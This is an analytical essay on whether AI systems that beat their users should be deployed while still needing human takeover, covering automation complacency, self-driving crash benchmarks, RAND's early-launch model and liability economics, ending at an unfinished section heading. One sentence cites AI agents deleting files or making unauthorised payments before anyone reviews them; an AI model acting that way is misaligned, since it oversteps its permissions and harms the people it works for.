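# Should AI that outperforms its users be deployed while it still needs human intervention?

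## What it means for an AI to outperform its users and still need them

An AI system can do a task better than most of its users and still sometimes need their help. A self-steering car may keep its lane on an ordinary motorway more reliably than a typical driver, then reach roadworks it cannot interpret. A diagnostic program may read routine scans more accurately than many doctors but fail on a rare disease. Residual intervention is the human action that such a system still needs in situations it cannot handle alone. Whether deployment leaves people better off depends on how much harm the system prevents when it works without help, and on how well someone steps in when it fails.

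*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this difficulty before modern AI, in industrial process plants and on flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators who mostly watch lose practice, so someone who once brought a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments may now overshoot and set it oscillating. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work demands more skill than average. The same system can therefore reduce harm in routine operation but increase it when something goes wrong.

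### Three comparisons

People often call an AI "better than humans" without saying whether anyone was helping it. An AI's unassisted performance is how well it does with no person checking or correcting it. Its supervised performance is how well the AI and the person overseeing it do together. Both differ from how well the person would do without the AI.

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 cases in 100 right, an AI working alone gets 90, and the two together get 86. A clinic that will keep its doctor either way should buy the AI, because 86 is better than 80, but a clinic that could let the AI work alone has reason to ask what the doctor adds. The combined score can't be calculated from the two separate scores. It would have been above 90 if the doctor had caught the AI's mistakes and left its correct answers alone. It can also fall below the doctor's own score of 80. Bainbridge cites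 a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

The invented clinic is fairly typical of what experiments find. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same team, had found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. It gave the name "human augmentation" to cases where the pair outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" to cases where the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

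In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI when the AI alone was better than they were. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes the 2024 data as showing that human involvement frequently reduced performance when the AI was already superior. These findings are compatible because a weaker human working with a stronger AI can do much better than the human alone and still do worse than the AI alone. It is doubtful how far this applies to any one product, since results varied enormously between experiments and only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes concern synergy. Averages over whole tasks are also weak evidence about the rare situations that a person is kept on hand to handle.

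In road testing, a supervised car's safety record is easily mistaken for the car's own. Several studies had found that automated test cars in California crashed less often than the general public. But Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that trained safety drivers sat in those cars and made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.67 million miles, or one every 23 miles. The low crash rate was therefore achieved under professional supervision. It doesn't show how the cars would do alone or with a tired owner at the wheel.

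### Better than which human?

The human benchmark is the human performance an AI is compared with, and proposed benchmarks differ widely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, has at least two experienced researchers attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its expert baseline. An AI could easily exceed one of these benchmarks and fall short of the other on the same task.

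Driving has the best numbers. Goodall used a study that recorded over 3,500 American drivers across 30 million miles, and put the crash rate for all driving at 20.2 per million miles, counting minor bumps that did no damage. For a "model" driver, who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, the rate was 13.5, or 33% lower. Most of that gap comes from attention. Taking out drunk driving alone lowers the rate only to 20.1, while taking out distracted driving alone lowers it to 13.5. (Drivers with a child in the back seat did better still, at 6.7.)

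An automated car that crashes 16 times per million miles would crash about a fifth less often than average, but nearly a fifth more often than the model driver. A careful person who switched to it would become less safe. Goodall describes a car that crashes at exactly the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober".

Developers sometimes choose the harder comparison. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) compared the company's system with a simulated driver who is always attentive. Drivers seem to want a similarly demanding standard. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most American drivers rate themselves safer than average and want a self-driving car to be safer than they believe they are before they would ride in one or allow it on public roads. They cannot all be right about their own driving, so this is better evidence of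 what people will accept than of what would reduce injuries.

Whether an AI reduces total harm depends on how it compares with the users it actually replaces. If drivers of every kind hand over the same share of their miles, the AI replaces the average driver, and the imaginary car at 16 crashes saves people. Holding it back until it matched the model driver would leave distracted drivers at the wheel. If only attentive drivers buy it, the same car makes the roads more dangerous. Who uses the car depends on price, marketing and who trusts it, none of which a crash rate measures.

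### Four ways of stepping in

How much a person has to do depends partly on design. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user of an AI agent (software that takes actions on someone's behalf), from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that developers choose among these roles and that capability does not determine the choice, since a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. When an AI still needs some human intervention, the useful distinctions are who notices the problem and how long that person then has to respond.

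| Form of intervention | What sets it off | Time to act | Whether the person can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring, as with Tesla's driver-supervised system | The person notices a fault | Often seconds or less | Seldom, in physical tasks |
| Answering the machine's request, as Waymo's remote helpers do | The system signals that it needs help | From under a second to minutes | Mostly avoidable if the system can stop and wait |
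| Taking cases sorted in advance, as when AI decides which mammograms need two readers | Software routes the case to a person | Minutes to days | Usually, for the cases that reach a person |
| Reviewing finished work | The person opens the result | As long as the workload allows | Only where the work has not yet taken effect |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats handover, the moment a task passes from the AI to a person, as the easiest thing for oversight to achieve, and error detection as harder. When a system correctly asks for help, it has already identified what it can't handle alone, whereas someone monitoring the system or reviewing its work has to find this out unaided.

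Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Constant monitoring wears down self-control. Bainbridge, relying on vigilance experiments by Mackworth, held that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. That may be too pessimistic, because Mackworth's signals were deliberately hard to see. In a 1963 listening experiment by Loeb and Binford, people missed about 70% of changes that barely rose above the background noise but only about 1% of clearly louder ones. An alarm can make a fault similarly obvious, but, as Bainbridge went on to point out, somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken.

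People monitor a system less closely as it proves reliable, a decline known as automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it affects both novices and experts when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational, up to a point, to look away from a system that works well. A driver who checks a car's steering a thousand times and finds nothing wrong has good evidence that the steering is reliable.

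When a machine needs a person to take over, success depends mostly on how much warning it gives. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that drivers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes road tests in which two cars issued takeover requests 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Drivers can't rely on such late requests, so they have to monitor the car all the time, however the manual describes the system. Success also depends on the driver. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main determinant of a successful takeover, followed by visual-manual coordination and driving experience. Warning time matters much less if the system can stop safely and wait for help. Bainbridge wanted automatic shut-down wherever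 it was simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to any failure that unfolds within seconds. Bainbridge argued that engineers should not build a plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

Triage means sorting cases so that human attention goes to those most likely to need it. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, conformal prediction. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set holds a single answer, that answer goes through automatically. If it holds several, a person picks among them. On certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. But the 95% applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among those that skip human review.

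People who review finished work usually have more time, but they often still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Sterz and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about training that exposes people to real system errors, though they call the overall record inconsistent. They also discuss having reviewers reach a judgement before seeing the machine's, but this loses much of the time the machine saved. Some work also takes effect before anyone reads it, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the examples of agents that delete files or make unauthorised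 payments.

### The break-even condition

All this can go into one inequality. The situations an AI meets are either ordinary ones, which it handles alone, or hard ones, which need a person. The share that are hard is *q*. In ordinary situations, people without AI cause harm *e*, and the AI causes harm *a*. In hard situations, the harm is *h* when an attentive user handles them without AI, and *g* when the AI is in use and a person has to step in.

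Without the AI, expected harm is (1 − *q*)*e* + *qh*. With it, expected harm is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qg*. Deployment reduces harm when the total with AI is smaller, and rearranging the terms gives the break-even condition:

(1 − *q*)(*e* − *a*) > *q*(*g* − *h*)

The left side is the harm avoided in ordinary situations, and the right side is the harm added where a person must step in. Every hard situation counts towards *g*, including those in which the system gave no warning and the person noticed nothing. The condition is somewhat strict on the AI because *h* assumes an attentive user, while real people who drive without assistance are sometimes looking at their phones when the hard situation arrives.

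With invented rates of *e* = 2, *a* = 0.4 and *h* = 10 injuries per million miles, the AI is five times safer than people on ordinary stretches. If 1% of miles are hard, the left side is 0.99 × 1.6 = 1.584. Dividing by 0.01 gives 158.4, so deployment reduces harm as long as *g*, the injury rate when people step in, stays below 168.4. That is almost seventeen times *h*, the rate for an attentive driver without AI. If 10% of miles are hard, the left side is 1.44 and the limit on *g* falls to 24.4, less than two and a half times *h*.

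The limit on *g* also depends on the benchmark. If the user is a careful driver with *e* = 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the limit at *q* = 10% is 10.9, which leaves almost no room for a clumsy handover. If *e* drops below *a*, the AI is worth having only if people handle hard situations better with it than without it.

The figures for 1% and 10% describe different roads, not the same roads before and after an engineering improvement. Unaided drivers cause 2.8 injuries per million miles on 10%-hard roads and 2.08 on 1%-hard roads. If engineers improve an AI on the same roads, the unaided total doesn't change. With *q* = 10% and *g* = 15, there are 1.86 injuries per million miles with the AI and 2.8 without it. If an upgrade then cuts *q* to 1% while *a* stays at 0.4, the new total with the AI is 0.396 + 0.01*g*. That total exceeds 1.86 once *g* exceeds 146.4, and 2.8 once *g* exceeds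 240.4. The upgrade would therefore increase injuries only if getting a tenth as many calls for help made people nearly ten times worse at answering them.

Whether that ever happens is an empirical question, but the direction of the effect is at least plausible. According to human-factors slides hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, because the person has lost track of the situation. In the terms used here, *e* − *a* and *g* − *h* can grow together. Settling the question therefore requires knowing how much a system has improved and how much worse its users have become at rescuing it.

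### What the inequality leaves out

The condition covers only harm. A system that passes may still cost too much, since somebody has to pay and train the people on standby. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need anybody, might require the greatest investment in training. If a system saves a lot of time, it may be worth having even if it narrowly fails. The comparison also depends on access. For a patient who has no doctor, *e* and *h* should describe the harm of going without one, so an AI that is worse than an average doctor could still pass.

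The totals also don't show who gets hurt. A car that protects many of its own occupants but injures a few more cyclists can satisfy the inequality, even though the cyclists didn't choose to buy it. The condition also covers only a single period. Developers learn from failures in use, so *a* and *q* may fall after deployment in a way they would not have in the laboratory.

Human skill also changes over time, probably in the other direction. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that long use of AI agents weakens the judgement that oversight needs, and that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire that judgement. Much of their evidence is early, and the pooled experiments in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish what happens to skills in the long run.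 But if the worry is right, the loss of skill raises *g*. It also raises *e* and *h*, because people who have forgotten how to do a task do it badly without help. If *e* and *h* are measured on those people, the AI will look better the more it has deskilled them, so the measurements ought to come from people who have stayed in practice.

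## RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting for safer cars

In 2017 automated cars were still prototypes with trained safety drivers, and American officials were asking how safe the cars had to be before the public could buy them. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, answered that they needed to be only moderately safer than a human driver. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, is the best-known argument that waiting for better automation leads to more deaths. It adds time to the break-even condition, because a regulator who compares only this year's crash rates ignores how much safer the cars may be in fifteen years and how many people will be riding in them by then.

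### How the model works

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a fairly simple calculation. Its user supplies guesses about how far Americans will drive, how much safer human-driven cars will become, how fast automated cars will spread, how much extra travel they will encourage, and how safe they will be at launch and later. The user also decides whether cars already on the road can receive later improvements. The model then estimates deaths in each year with automated cars and without them. If total travel stays the same, the lives saved in a year are roughly:

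deaths without automated cars × share of miles they drive × their safety advantage

If 40,000 people would otherwise die in a year, and automated cars drive half of all miles and are 20% safer than human drivers, they save 4,000 lives that year. Kalra and Groves stress that such figures are not forecasts, since they depend on guesses about the inputs.

For *The Enemy of Good* they compared three rules. One let companies sell automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver, and the others held the cars back until they were 75% or 90% safer. The researchers ran these rules through 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two examples:

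- **Early launch:** Cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of American miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
- **Late launch:** Nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of miles in only 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

In this pair, waiting therefore leads to 520,000 more deaths. Across the futures, Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10% rule saved thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. The rule did better in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term, when the difference was often more than half a million lives. At best, waiting roughly tied with the rule in the long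 term, but according to RAND that would require rapid improvement without widespread deployment, which the researchers considered implausible.

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). Running 500 futures only partly answers this, because a result that holds in all of them is still only as good as the range somebody chose. (Kalra's spouse was also president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

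### Where the saved lives come from

A cruder calculation can be used to test which assumptions matter. It assumes that adoption and improvement are linear, adoption stops at 80%, every car on the road receives each improvement, and annual road deaths would stay constant without automated cars. Under these assumptions, the early launch prevents 21.0 years' worth of American road deaths by 2070, and the late launch prevents 10.8. The ratio between them is 1.94, close enough to the 1.90 in RAND's example for this purpose. The table gives results in years' worth of road deaths prevented by 2070.

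| Assumption | Launch in 2020 at 10% safer | Wait until 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's example: cars become 90% safer in 2035 after an early launch, in 2040 otherwise | 21.0 | 10.8 |
| Early launch doesn't speed improvement: 90% safer in 2040 either way | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Progress is fast regardless: 90% safer in 2025 either way | 21.5 | 21.6 |
| Cars launched early never get beyond 10% safer | 2.4 | 10.8 |

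Most of the early launch's lead in prevented deaths comes from adoption. By 2040, automated cars already drive 40% of miles in the early case, while in the late case they are only starting to reach customers. Kalra and Groves also emphasize learning through deployment. Driving software improves with experience of varied roads and weather, which small test fleets gather slowly. But if early sales do nothing to speed improvement, the early launch loses only half a year's worth of prevented deaths.

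The length of the wait depends much more on learning. RAND sets the late launch in 2040 because it assumes that nearly perfect cars are hard to build without wide use. If engineers could build them by 2025 anyway, no lives would be lost by waiting, as the third row shows. The argument for launching early also depends on the early cars continuing to improve. Cars that stayed 10% safer would save less than a quarter as many lives as nearly perfect cars that arrived 20 years later.

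Cars that were 10% *more* dangerous than human drivers in 2020 would still prevent about 20.9 years' worth of deaths if they became 90% safer by 2035. A year earlier, in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra suggested that launching cars "not quite as safe as human drivers" might save more lives overall if they improved quickly. The arithmetic therefore supports early launch in general and gives no special support to a 10% threshold. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to sell a car known to be worse than a human driver needs a reason other than the total number of deaths by 2070.

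Regulators would also struggle to tell whether a car met the safety threshold. Kalra calculated in a 2016 commentary that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* puts the distance needed to demonstrate reliability at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. A rule allowing the sale of cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would therefore need another way to measure safety, which nobody had in 2017.

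### A car that never hands over

The model has no input for human intervention, so each automated car has one level of safety in a given year, whether or not a person sometimes has to take over. Kalra (2017) told a congressional committee that the testimony, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, was mostly about vehicles that can operate without a human driver some or all of the time. Modeling such vehicles is reasonable, but many people have since applied the conclusion to cars that a person has to watch.

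The omission doesn't matter if the 10% comes from the records of ordinary owners, because those records already include deaths after bad handovers. But the figure can be very misleading if it comes from miles the software drove alone, or from test cars with professionals ready to take the wheel. Suppose human drivers are equally safe on all miles, and a car is 10% safer than they are on the 99% of miles it handles itself. An almost elevenfold rise in deaths on the remaining 1% would cancel the gain. If a person has to step in on 10% of miles, a 90% rise in deaths on those miles is enough.

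A supervised car may also improve more slowly than RAND's curve, because automation complacency can cancel part of each gain in the software.

### The people killed are not the people saved

Suppose 100 people would die with human drivers and 90 would die with automated cars. The 90 would include some people who would have survived with human drivers. Perhaps 60 of the original 100 would live and 50 other people would die. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the philosopher Patrick Lin's version of this worry, that one group may become safer at another's expense.

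Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a writer who finds it odd that road trials continue after deaths that would surely have halted a drug trial. The writer doesn't think it's good enough to reply that human drivers would have killed people anyway. Katwala's *Driverless cars 'could save thousands of lives' even if they're not perfect* reports that Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at Leeds, couldn't see how it was morally justifiable "to use humans as guinea pigs".

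One reply is that a regulator who waits also decides who dies. Waiting means the deaths of the 60 people whom automated cars would have saved, and they didn't consent to the risk from drunk drivers either. Before the cars go on sale, nobody knows who will be among the 60 and who will be among the 50. If the cars lower the risk for drivers, pedestrians and cyclists alike, each of them has reason to want the cars on the road.

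That reply works only if risk falls for every group, and RAND's totals can't show whether it does. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* says developers should at a minimum avoid a net increase in harm, and should also avoid concentrations of risk. It also points out that a bad software update can undo a safety gain, whereas safety rises steadily in RAND's examples.

Kalra's testimony acknowledged the danger of early automated cars, comparing them to teenage drivers, who need practice to become good and endanger others while they get it. Learner's permits limit that danger, and Kalra proposed something similar for automated cars, with lower safety thresholds for demonstration projects in controlled environments and higher ones for sale to the public. At the time, companies could sell at most 2,500 vehicles a year under each safety-based exemption from federal standards,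 and Congress was considering raising the limit to 100,000. Kalra preferred to start with the smaller number and raise it once the vehicles had proved safe. This approach answers much of Carsten's objection, but it also gives up some of the early deployment that produces RAND's large totals.

### A backlash could cost more than waiting

People may not forgive a machine for a crash they would forgive in a person. Gustav Markkula, also at Leeds, told Katwala that public acceptance might be very low for cars that crash less often than people do, but in new ways. Groves shared the concern, warning in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that deaths among an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years".

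The straight-line calculation suggests that waiting until 2040 would prevent more deaths on average only if the chance of such a freeze is above about 76%, even assuming that nearly perfect cars would provoke no backlash. If a crash stops the early launch almost at once, and the same cars start again in 2040 with the same slow adoption, they prevent 7.5 years' worth of deaths by 2070. Waiting for nearly perfect cars prevents 10.8, and an early launch that goes well prevents 21.0.

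A short delay is much easier to justify. Moving the whole early launch back five years would add 3.6 years' worth of deaths, so if five years of preparation removed the risk of a freeze, the delay would be expected to save lives overall whenever that risk was above about 27%. People who cite the report for its headline tend to leave out that Kalra came to a similar position, telling RAND that the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" barely better than average and nearly perfect.

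### The average driver is sometimes drunk

RAND compares self-driving cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, distracted or tired. According to Kalra, alcohol is a factor in 29% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%, with some overlap. By Goodall's figures, a self-driving car that crashed 10% less often than the average human driver would still crash about 35% more often than the attentive model driver.

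This affects total deaths only if careful drivers adopt the cars sooner than others do. Even then, RAND's assumed rate of improvement limits the problem. If the cars improved linearly from 10% safer in 2020 to 90% safer in 2035, they would match Goodall's model driver after a little over four years, when they would be driving less than 9% of miles.

In a 2016 commentary, Kalra worried that manufacturers held to the average-driver standard would make cars only as safe as required. Under a careful-driver standard, which British law has since adopted, cars built only to the minimum would be safer.

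### What happened after 2017

RAND's example was nearly right about the launch date but far too optimistic about adoption. Waymo opened its public driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute. By 2024 it was driving about 39 million miles a year without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Center for Sustainable Systems (2026) reports that the company has driven 170.7 million miles in total, about 0.006% of the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. If adoption had followed a straight line from RAND's early launch date, automated cars would account for 12% of miles by 2026. Adoption usually starts more slowly than a straight line, but that projection is about 2,000 times Waymo's figure.

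The federal government did not delay the cars by demanding near-perfection. The AV START Act, a 2018 bill to create a national framework for automated vehicles, failed in Congress. Waymo expanded city by city and sold rides, while RAND had imagined consumers buying the cars. VTPI, a transport policy institute sceptical of optimistic forecasts, expects the first commercial vehicles to be expensive and limited in what they can do. The 520,000 figure is therefore a weaker guide to policy, because it counts lives lost when a safety rule delays the cars. If cost and technical limits delay them instead, loosening the rule saves far fewer people.

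The evidence on the prediction about learning is mixed. Groves told Medical Xpress that cars might take a very long time to handle all conditions far better than people, yet bring huge benefits in some conditions, and Waymo's city-by-city service is consistent with that. But Waymo now reports far fewer injury crashes than would be expected from human benchmarks. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) disputes that the evidence is good enough and argues that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes in any case. If Waymo's figures hold up, its cars achieved large safety gains while driving a negligible share of American miles, which is close to the condition that Kalra and Groves found implausible. Waymo did learn on public roads, so its record supports Kalra's staged approach more than it supports either a long wait or mass sales of cars that are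 10% safer than human drivers.

The twenty-year freeze has not happened either. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) describes crashes, traffic violations and interference with emergency crews. One major operator that had deployed extensively in the city has shut down, while another runs a full commercial service there.

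## Economic models of deploying AI to inattentive users

Kalra and Groves left out the person who sometimes has to take over from an automated car, but economists have built models around that person. Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana ask who should pay when an AI's user becomes inattentive and then intervenes badly. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans ask whether an employer should give the final decision to an AI or to a person who works harder when in charge. In both models, a more capable AI makes people less careful, a drawback that testing the AI alone would not reveal.

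### How the liability model works

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. In the model that Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) set out in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, events happen in this order:

1. A policymaker decides what share of any harm the user pays for and what share the maker pays for.
2. The maker, who has no competitors, decides how many situations the AI can handle without help, and sets a price.
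3. Users see how much the AI can handle and decide whether to buy it.
4. Buyers step in whenever the AI needs help. Everyone else handles every situation themselves.
5. If harm results, the user and the maker pay their shares.

Let *q* be the share of situations that need human intervention, as in the break-even condition. Each intervention requires effort *k* from the user. The maker can spend money to lower *q*, and each further reduction costs more than the last.

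A fully attentive user takes the right action and causes no harm, while an inattentive user partly follows habit and does something between the right action and the usual one. For example, a driver who usually steers straight but needs to swerve two metres will swerve only a metre and a half if they are 75% attentive. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that attention falls as the AI handles more situations. They also suggest that harm might grow with the square of the error, so that doubling a user's inattention would quadruple the harm.

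Obidzinski and Oytana make two assumptions when they say that the AI "outperforms" its users. The first is that the AI causes no harm in the situations it handles alone. The second is that expected harm always falls as the AI improves. Expected harm is *qg*, where *q* is the probability that a user has to step in and *g* is the average harm when that happens. As the AI improves, *g* rises because users pay less attention, but they assume that *q* falls fast enough to outweigh this.

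An AI with *q* = 1 does nothing, so its users cause the same harm as unaided people, *h*. If *qg* falls as *q* drops below 1, it is below *h* for every AI that does anything, so every system the maker could sell passes the break-even condition by assumption.

Obidzinski and Oytana find that everyone should use the AI, but this result largely follows from their assumptions that the AI reduces harm and saves effort, and that these benefits justify its development. The model therefore can't be used to show that an AI should be deployed while it still needs human help. It is useful for working out who should pay for the harm if deployment is a good idea.

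If harm grows with the square of the error, the assumption about harm holds only if an upgrade that halves the number of interventions raises users' inattention by at most 41%. That seems plausible for some products and doubtful for others, and the paper contains no measurements.

### Why making the maker pay can help or backfire

Obidzinski and Oytana divide users into "naive" and "sophisticated". Both groups are equally inattentive, but only sophisticated users know it. Naive users expect to handle every situation perfectly, with or without the AI, so they value it only for the effort it saves. Sophisticated users will also pay for the harm it helps them avoid.

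The paper's numerical example violates one of the paper's assumptions, because the less autonomous system raises expected harm from 10 to 12. The following illustration has the same structure but uses different invented numbers. Each intervention requires user effort valued at 40, and the development cost is averaged over all potential users.

| | No AI | Modest system | Advanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
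| Share of situations needing a person | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Harm per situation the person handles | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Development cost | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Total cost to society if everyone uses it | 50 | 38 | 36 |
| Most an unaware user would pay | – | 16 | 32 |
| Most an aware user would pay, if liable for all harm | – | 17 | 36 |

The advanced system is best for society. Suppose users are liable for all harm and the maker wants to sell to everyone. The maker can't charge more than unaware users will pay, so the advanced system brings in 16 more than the modest one but costs 17 more to develop. The maker therefore sells the modest system. The advanced system would also prevent 3 units of harm, but unaware users won't pay for that because they don't expect to cause any.

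If the maker is liable instead, preventing those 3 units saves it money. Selling the advanced system to everyone now earns 4, and selling the modest one earns 2. Liability therefore leads the maker to invest in autonomy, and the total cost to society falls from 38 to 36.

But the maker can also raise the price and sell only to aware users. Liability doesn't affect the profit from this strategy, because aware users accept a price increase equal to the damages they no longer expect to pay. If half of all users are aware, selling only to them earns at most 3.5, so the maker still prefers to sell the advanced system to everyone for a profit of 4. If three quarters are aware, selling only them the modest system earns 7.75. Unaware users then go without AI, and the total cost to society rises to 42.25. Expected harm is 9.25, slightly more than the 9 expected if the maker paid no damages.

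Sharing liability can solve this. If three quarters of users are aware of their own inattention, the maker sells the advanced system to everyone when it has to pay between 33.3% and 37.5% of the harm. It sells the modest system if its share is smaller and raises the price if its share is larger. A legislature that doesn't know how many users are aware would have difficulty setting a share within such a narrow range.

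Liability can also keep the AI off the market. If no users are aware and both systems cost 5 more to develop, a maker who pays for all harm loses money on either one, even though society would be better off with the modest system than with no AI. The maker would earn 6 from the modest system if it paid for none of the harm.

In the paper's formal model, a maker that sells to everyone invests enough in autonomy only if it pays for all the harm. If it sells only to aware users, it chooses the best level of autonomy for that smaller market, however liability is divided. Raising the user's share of liability makes the lower price needed to sell to everyone relatively more profitable, which can lead to wider use of the AI.

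### What changes when users know they are inattentive

If all users are aware of their inattention, the maker in the illustration sells the advanced system to everyone, however liability is divided. Users will pay 19 more for it than for the modest system, and it costs 17 more to develop. The case for holding the maker liable therefore depends on users not knowing they are inattentive, not just being inattentive.

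Obidzinski and Oytana also consider aware users who can make an effort to be more attentive. The value of that effort to a user depends on how often they have to step in, multiplied by their share of the harm. Someone who steps in 20% of the time and pays for half the harm has a tenth as much reason to stay attentive as an unaided person who pays for all of it. The best policy in this version is for users to pay for all the harm, since the product's price already gives the maker a reason to invest and liability gives users a reason to stay attentive. This result assumes that all users are aware. Obidzinski and Oytana expect a more complicated trade-off when only some are, but they don't solve for it.

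Informing users might be better than adjusting liability, and the paper suggests that the maker could do this itself. In the illustration, if users are liable and three quarters are aware, convincing the rest would raise the maker's profit from 11 to 14. The advertising would be odd, because it would have to persuade people that they are worse drivers than they think. It would be profitable only if the AI actually reduced harm.

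*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies users who overestimate the accuracy of an AI that gives advice. Users should again bear all the liability if they judge the accuracy correctly, but if they overestimate it, holding the maker partly liable can help. Otherwise the maker can profit from their mistake by choosing a level of accuracy that is too low or too high, depending on how users misjudge the benefit of further improvement.

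These models leave out some of the damage that ignorance could cause. In the 2024 model, unaware users are exactly as attentive as aware ones, so their ignorance affects only what they buy and what the maker builds. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) lets people's beliefs about an AI change how carefully they check it. In its model, a worker with limited hours sets up projects, lets the AI attempt them and reviews the results. A stronger AI never reduces the number of successful projects if the worker judges it correctly, but if the worker overestimates it enough, it can reduce that number to below what the worker would achieve alone.

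For illustration, take a worker with 100 hours, who needs an hour to set up each project and has a 63% chance of fixing a failed one in an hour of review:

| AI available | AI's real success rate | Success rate the worker expects | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.8 |
| Weaker AI | 9.5% | 29% | 31.6 |
| Stronger AI | 18% | 50% | 18.1 |
| Stronger AI, judged correctly | 18% | 18% | 35.1 |

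With the stronger AI, the overconfident worker stops reviewing and starts 100 projects, of which about 18 succeed. Qi and Wang count successful projects and don't model injuries, but the same behavior could easily violate Obidzinski and Oytana's assumption that expected harm always falls. A better AI might be more dangerous when an unaware user also overrates it.

### What changes if the AI does not outperform its users

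If we drop the assumption that expected harm falls, wide adoption is not necessarily good. Suppose users of the advanced system become so inattentive that each intervention causes 150 units of harm, and no other system is available. Expected harm is then 30, compared with 10 without AI, and the total cost to society is 60, compared with 50.

Unaware users would still pay 32 because they expect to cause no harm. If everyone is unaware and users are liable, the maker earns 10 by selling a product that makes society worse off. If the maker is liable, it would lose 20, so it doesn't sell the AI. Maker liability slows adoption, which was its main drawback when the AI outperformed its users but is a benefit here. Aware users would pay only 12, which wouldn't cover development, so the product would stay off the market even without maker liability. The maker would therefore have a reason to keep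 users unaware.

The paper's original example is an intermediate case. Its modest system increases expected harm from 10 to 12 but reduces the total cost to society from 50 to 41, because it saves users effort. That is a gain only if it is acceptable to let a driver's convenience offset a cyclist's injuries. Someone who puts safety first could accept the arithmetic and still oppose selling the system.

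The model assumes that the AI causes no harm in situations it handles alone, but it may. In the original table, the advanced system's users cause 6 units of expected harm and unaided people cause 10, so the system remains safer than unaided people only if it causes less than 4 units on its own.

### Why an employer might leave the decision to a person

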